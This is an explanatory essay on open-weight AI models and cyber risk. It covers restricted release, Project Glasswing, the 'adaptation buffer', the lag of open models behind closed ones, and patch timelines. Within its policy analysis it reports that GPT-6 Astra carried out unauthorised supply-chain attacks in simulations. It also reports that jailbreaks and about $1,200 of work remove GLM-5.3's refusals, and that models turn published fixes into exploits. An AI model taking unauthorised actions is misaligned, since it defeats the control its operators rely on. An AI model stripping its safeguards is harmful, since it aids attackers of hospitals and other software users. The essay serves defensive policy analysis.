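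Most of these benefits don't depend on having the most capable model. A model for summarising letters or sorting invoices can save a business money without giving criminals anything they lack. The case for publishing such models is strong. It is much weaker for the first open model that can reliably break into company networks or guide a novice through making a pathogen, because its release adds the most danger and nobody can reverse it. The added danger depends on what criminals can already download, so blocking a release achieves little if an equally dangerous model is already available.

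### What rules can still reach

Legal rules have the most influence before a developer publishes the weights. The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable models apply even if the developer plans to publish the weights. The US proposals to block dangerous releases could also apply before publication, but a block imposed later would stop only new official downloads. National rules are also harder to enforce against developers abroad.

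Moonshot released K3.1 Pro through its own services on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. A developer that finds a serious problem during such a gap can still cancel or postpone the open release. But twelve days is short, and AISI published its results about five weeks after the weights were due. A law could require developers to give outside testers the model earlier and wait for their findings before releasing the weights. Honest users would have to wait longer, but they would still get the model if it passed.

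After a model is released, regulators can still set duties for the companies that host it. At one byte per weight, a model with 3 trillion weights needs about 3,000 gigabytes of memory, far more than a personal computer has. Many users will therefore rent access from a company that can run filters, monitor accounts and respond to reports of misuse. A developer could also require these safeguards in its licence for hosts. Such duties would have much less effect on small image models, which run on home computers, and their effect on large models will fade as hardware gets cheaper. Sites that distribute models can remove versions built for abuse, which makes them harder to find, though copies will remain elsewhere.

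Rules can also apply to businesses and public bodies that use open models. According to TechInformed, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to decide, before connecting an AI agent to real data, who owns it, who monitors it and who can stop it. The Centre also advises giving the agent no more access than it needs. A regulator could make this advice mandatory for hospitals or power companies, whichever model they use.

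Criminal law still applies to someone who misuses a downloaded model, but the police will have a harder time finding them because no AI company has a record of what they asked.

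## How much time restricted release buys

The best time to keep a dangerous ability from criminals is before any open-weight model has it, because nobody can recall a downloaded model. A developer that restricts its own model can't stop other developers from catching up, so restriction only delays criminals' access. The delay is useful only if defenders can do enough in that time.

### Measuring the adaptation buffer

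Toner calls this time the adaptation buffer. For a given capability it is a simple subtraction:

buffer = date malicious users can cheaply get the capability − date defenders can start to act on it

Defenders can sometimes act on a warning alone. A hospital that expects more attacks can improve its backups without using the new model. But someone needs that model, or one nearly as good, to find unknown flaws in the software the hospital relies on. Early access and good forecasts help defenders get ready sooner, while secrecy and slow vetting delay them.

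Attackers get a restricted model's capabilities sooner if another developer publishes an equivalent model, if someone steals the weights, or if running such a model gets cheaper. The timing varies by attacker, since a spy agency can afford a capability long before a petty criminal can. Defenders also become ready at different times, because a browser maker with early access can start work at once, while a hospital has to wait for its suppliers to publish fixes.

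### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The model could build complete exploits (working attacks on a software flaw) without human help. Anthropic shared it with selected organisations under Project Glasswing, saying it wanted industry partners and open-source developers to begin securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available.

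The partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). These discoveries protect users only after someone has confirmed each flaw, written a fix and got people to install it.

Confirming the bugs the models reported took a lot of work at first. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that about 30% of findings were false alarms at Palo Alto Networks, a security company testing Mythos and two other models, though the rate fell as the company trained the model on the systems it was searching. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, Mythos found one low-severity bug along with several false alarms.

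In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in Mythos's ability to build exploits, about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI couldn't tell how much better Mythos was at finding flaws, because Glasswing also brought a surge in spending. Anthropic had put more than $100 million behind the effort, and an older model would probably have found many flaws with that much funding.

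The review found a clear improvement in the ability to build exploits, which makes the case for restriction stronger than the case for Glasswing's results. Criminals need working exploits. An exploit also helps defenders decide which flaws to repair first, but they mostly need to find the flaws.

Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch caused no catastrophe. But GPT-5.5 ran on OpenAI's servers, where the company could filter requests and close accounts. Its launch is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if anyone could download such a model.

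### Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra

On 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its safeguards sent some sensitive requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5, a modest improvement on Mythos Preview, remained restricted.

If the classifier wrongly flags a question from the maintainer of the hospital's scheduling program, she still gets an answer from a weaker model, which may be good enough for an ordinary bug. She would get nothing if the question were blocked. The company can therefore set the classifier to flag more requests with less harm to honest users. An intruder whose request is flagged also gets an answer, but one that adds less to what he could get elsewhere.

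The arrangement still depends on the classifier. Only users Anthropic had approved could access Mythos Preview, whereas any Fable 5 customer could get the stronger model's help with a jailbreak that gets past the classifier.

OpenAI's first step with Astra was to pause training for two weeks in August. Announcing the pause warned defenders but did not give them a model they could use.

The two companies' policies on finished models are more alike. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that both require organisations to register before using the models most capable of building exploits. OpenAI had already done this with GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it made more permissive in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

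Registration deals with untrustworthy users, but a model can also misbehave when a trusted user is running it. On 28 September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, and more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks reach a target through software it gets from someone else.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between closed and open-weight models gives a rough forecast of the attackers' date, but researchers get quite different figures for it.

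In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open model's lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because 29 more days had passed. A gap measured on release day is therefore shorter than one measured just before the next open model arrives.

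The gap seems to be longer for hacking. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well on Epoch AI's cyber index as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Z.ai published the model's weights in August.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The range reflects two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer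 such simulations. In December, AISI found that the gap had stayed roughly the same.

| Source | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |

Part of the difference may come from the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, on purpose or by accident, so public scores may overstate what open models can do.

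Developers' choices also affect how far open models trail closed ones. Moonshot cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before publishing it, which would widen the gap in hacking without much affecting the gap in general ability. But open models don't always trail further in hacking. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 similar to a six-month-old closed model overall and to a four-month-old one on cyber.

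All these figures compare models that researchers could test. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Private models don't help defenders unless the companies share them or at least warn people about them.

### When the Mythos buffer closed

Counting forward from 7 April, when the first Glasswing partners could start work, the published gaps give these dates for an open equivalent of Mythos Preview:

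| Gap | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| 93 days (general) | 9 July 2026 |
| 4–7 months (cyber, AISI) | 7 August to 7 November 2026 |
| 6–7 months (cyber, Epoch AI) | 7 October to 7 November 2026 |
| 6–10 months (cyber, AISI's figure for most of 2025) | 7 October 2026 to 7 February 2027 |

Someone planning in April with the 2025 figures would have expected a buffer of at least six months, but for building exploits it lasted less than five. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and delayed releasing its weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That puts the open release at about 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic's announcement.

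Anthropic then compared the two models, and *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) relays the results. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for known bugs in part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On 100 harder tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 4%, Mythos Preview 6% and GLM-5.2 zero.

GLM-5.3's own safeguards did little to delay attackers. Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had a reason to make the model look dangerous, but Epoch AI's researchers met no refusals when they later used it to attack a browser.

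On Epoch AI's index, the buffer remained. Six or seven months before August was January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The index combines many cyber tests, so GLM-5.3 could be nearly as good at building exploits and still lag at other parts of an attack. AISI's simulated networks test more of those parts, and the wait was similar there. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, performed about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released 148 days earlier.

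Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models had already made restricting Mythos pointless. That was about two months too early, since the best open model at the time couldn't do any of Anthropic's 100 harder tasks.

The end of the buffer didn't bring immediate disaster. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after the model's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This is weak evidence against the most alarming predictions, because victims often discover intrusions late and can rarely tell which model an intruder ran on his own computer.

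### Whether five months is enough to patch

It takes about five months to fix a flaw in software that millions of people use and get half the users to install the fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives a supplier 90 days to publish a fix. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after fixes became available to install them for half of the critical flaws that attackers were already exploiting.

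Suppose a Glasswing partner found a flaw in the hospital's scheduling program on the first day and the supplier needed all 90 days:

90 + 55 = 145 days

Half of the program's users would still have been exposed on 30 August, two days after an open model could help attack them. A flaw found in June would have left almost all users exposed. A supplier that published its repair in ten days would have given customers 133 days to install it. A faster supplier can therefore protect a hospital as much as a much longer restriction can.

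A capable open model also makes it easier for attackers to work out a flaw from its published fix. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this with GLM-5.3 and Firefox. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before the update reaches users. The researchers gave the model those changes and up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from any visitor's computer.

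It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 each. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Firefox updates weekly, so an attacker could have had days to use the page before users were safe.

Preparing the experiment cost much more. The researchers spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, and about as much again on an unsuccessful attempt at Chrome. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a second, previously unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October. This should make further attacks of this kind harder, since fixing one flaw can block an attack that depends on several.

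Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep repairs private until they can ship them, and to ship them sooner. This would help once there is no longer a quiet period in which to catch up. It would do less for organisations that already have a backlog of repairs to install. In April, Chmura expected attacks on known but unpatched flaws to increase.

### What shortens the buffer

Distillation lets a developer catch up with a rival's hosted model by training on its answers, which avoids much of the trial and error that went into building it.

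An April 2026 White House memorandum said that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) quotes this in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* and replies that it is no longer always true, citing the hacking ability of GLM-5.1. If distilled models always fell short, defenders would keep some of the extra time that restricted release gives them even after a model was copied, but Lebovic's example suggests that they shouldn't count on this.

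Restricted release gives some protection, because a rival can't collect answers from a model it can't use. The protection weakens when the developer sells a model of the same class to everyone. Fable 5's routing should have kept some of the most sensitive answers away from rivals too, but they could still learn from its answers to ordinary programming requests.

A developer can also improve its models quickly without copying anyone. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from about two months of further training. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". Axios reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks, so only the size of the improvement can have surprised the company. A forecast based on the usual gap between models can miss a jump like this.

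Most criminals can't use a capability until it is cheap, so falling costs bring forward the date when attackers can use it. AISI estimated that a long attempt on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's refusals at about $1,200. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a home computer match the frontier within a year. Criminals who can rent larger machines don't have to wait that long.

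If a model's weights were stolen, restricted release would no longer delay whoever had them. The thief would get the whole model, without the losses that distillation can cause. A government that stole a model would probably keep it secret, so most criminals would still have to wait. But defenders might not know that their most dangerous opponent already had it.

AI agents may also be able to rebuild a restricted tool without stealing anything. Scientists sometimes limit access to a biological AI tool but publish a paper explaining how it works so that other researchers can check the method. In October 2026 AISI tested whether leading coding agents could re-create such tools from limited information, and considered the implications for access controls. Rebuilding a tool used to require a skilled programmer with time to spare. If an agent can do the work, restricting the finished tool achieves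 little unless the scientists also withhold some of the details or data, which makes their work harder to check.

### Who gets to start early

Restriction gives some defenders a head start over others. Z.ai objected to this when it launched GLM-5.3. According to Baptista and Chen, it argued that advanced cyber-defence tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, rather than controlled by a few users of closed models. Early access can also give a security company a commercial advantage, because it can improve its products before its competitors can.

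One reply is that people can benefit from Glasswing without taking part in it. When a partner fixes a security flaw in a browser, everyone who uses that browser is safer, including small firms unknown to Anthropic. Anthropic also gave access to some open-source developers, whose code many other programs rely on.

This reply is convincing for common software but weak for the hospital's scheduling program. Only a few hundred hospitals might use the program, and its supplier is unlikely to be on anyone's list of critical partners. Criminals with an open model can search it for flaws as easily as a browser, and perhaps with better results, since nobody has examined it carefully before.

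An immediate open release would give the small supplier no head start, because criminals would get access on the same day. Z.ai instead gave selected security partners access two weeks before it published the weights, so it accepted the principle of a head start but allowed very little time for one.

Widening access during the restricted period would help more, but each new participant is another account that a criminal could steal. If every organisation had an independent 0.1% chance of losing control of its account, the chance of at least one loss would be:

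With 50 organisations: 1 − 0.999<sup>50</sup> ≈ 5%

With 5,000 organisations: 1 − 0.999<sup>5,000</sup> ≈ 99%

The 0.1% is only an illustration. A stolen account is also much less serious than stolen weights, because the developer can monitor the account and shut it down. A developer could therefore start with a small group and add suppliers in stages, beginning with those whose failure would hurt the most people.

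IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* recommends extending programmes like Glasswing to operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment such as power stations, and publicly funding the search for flaws in open-source software. Small suppliers could get similar help without having access to the restricted model themselves. A public team could use the model to examine the hospital's scheduling program, then report the flaw to the supplier with a proposed repair. The supplier would still have to test the repair and get it to every hospital before someone could use an open model to find the same flaw.
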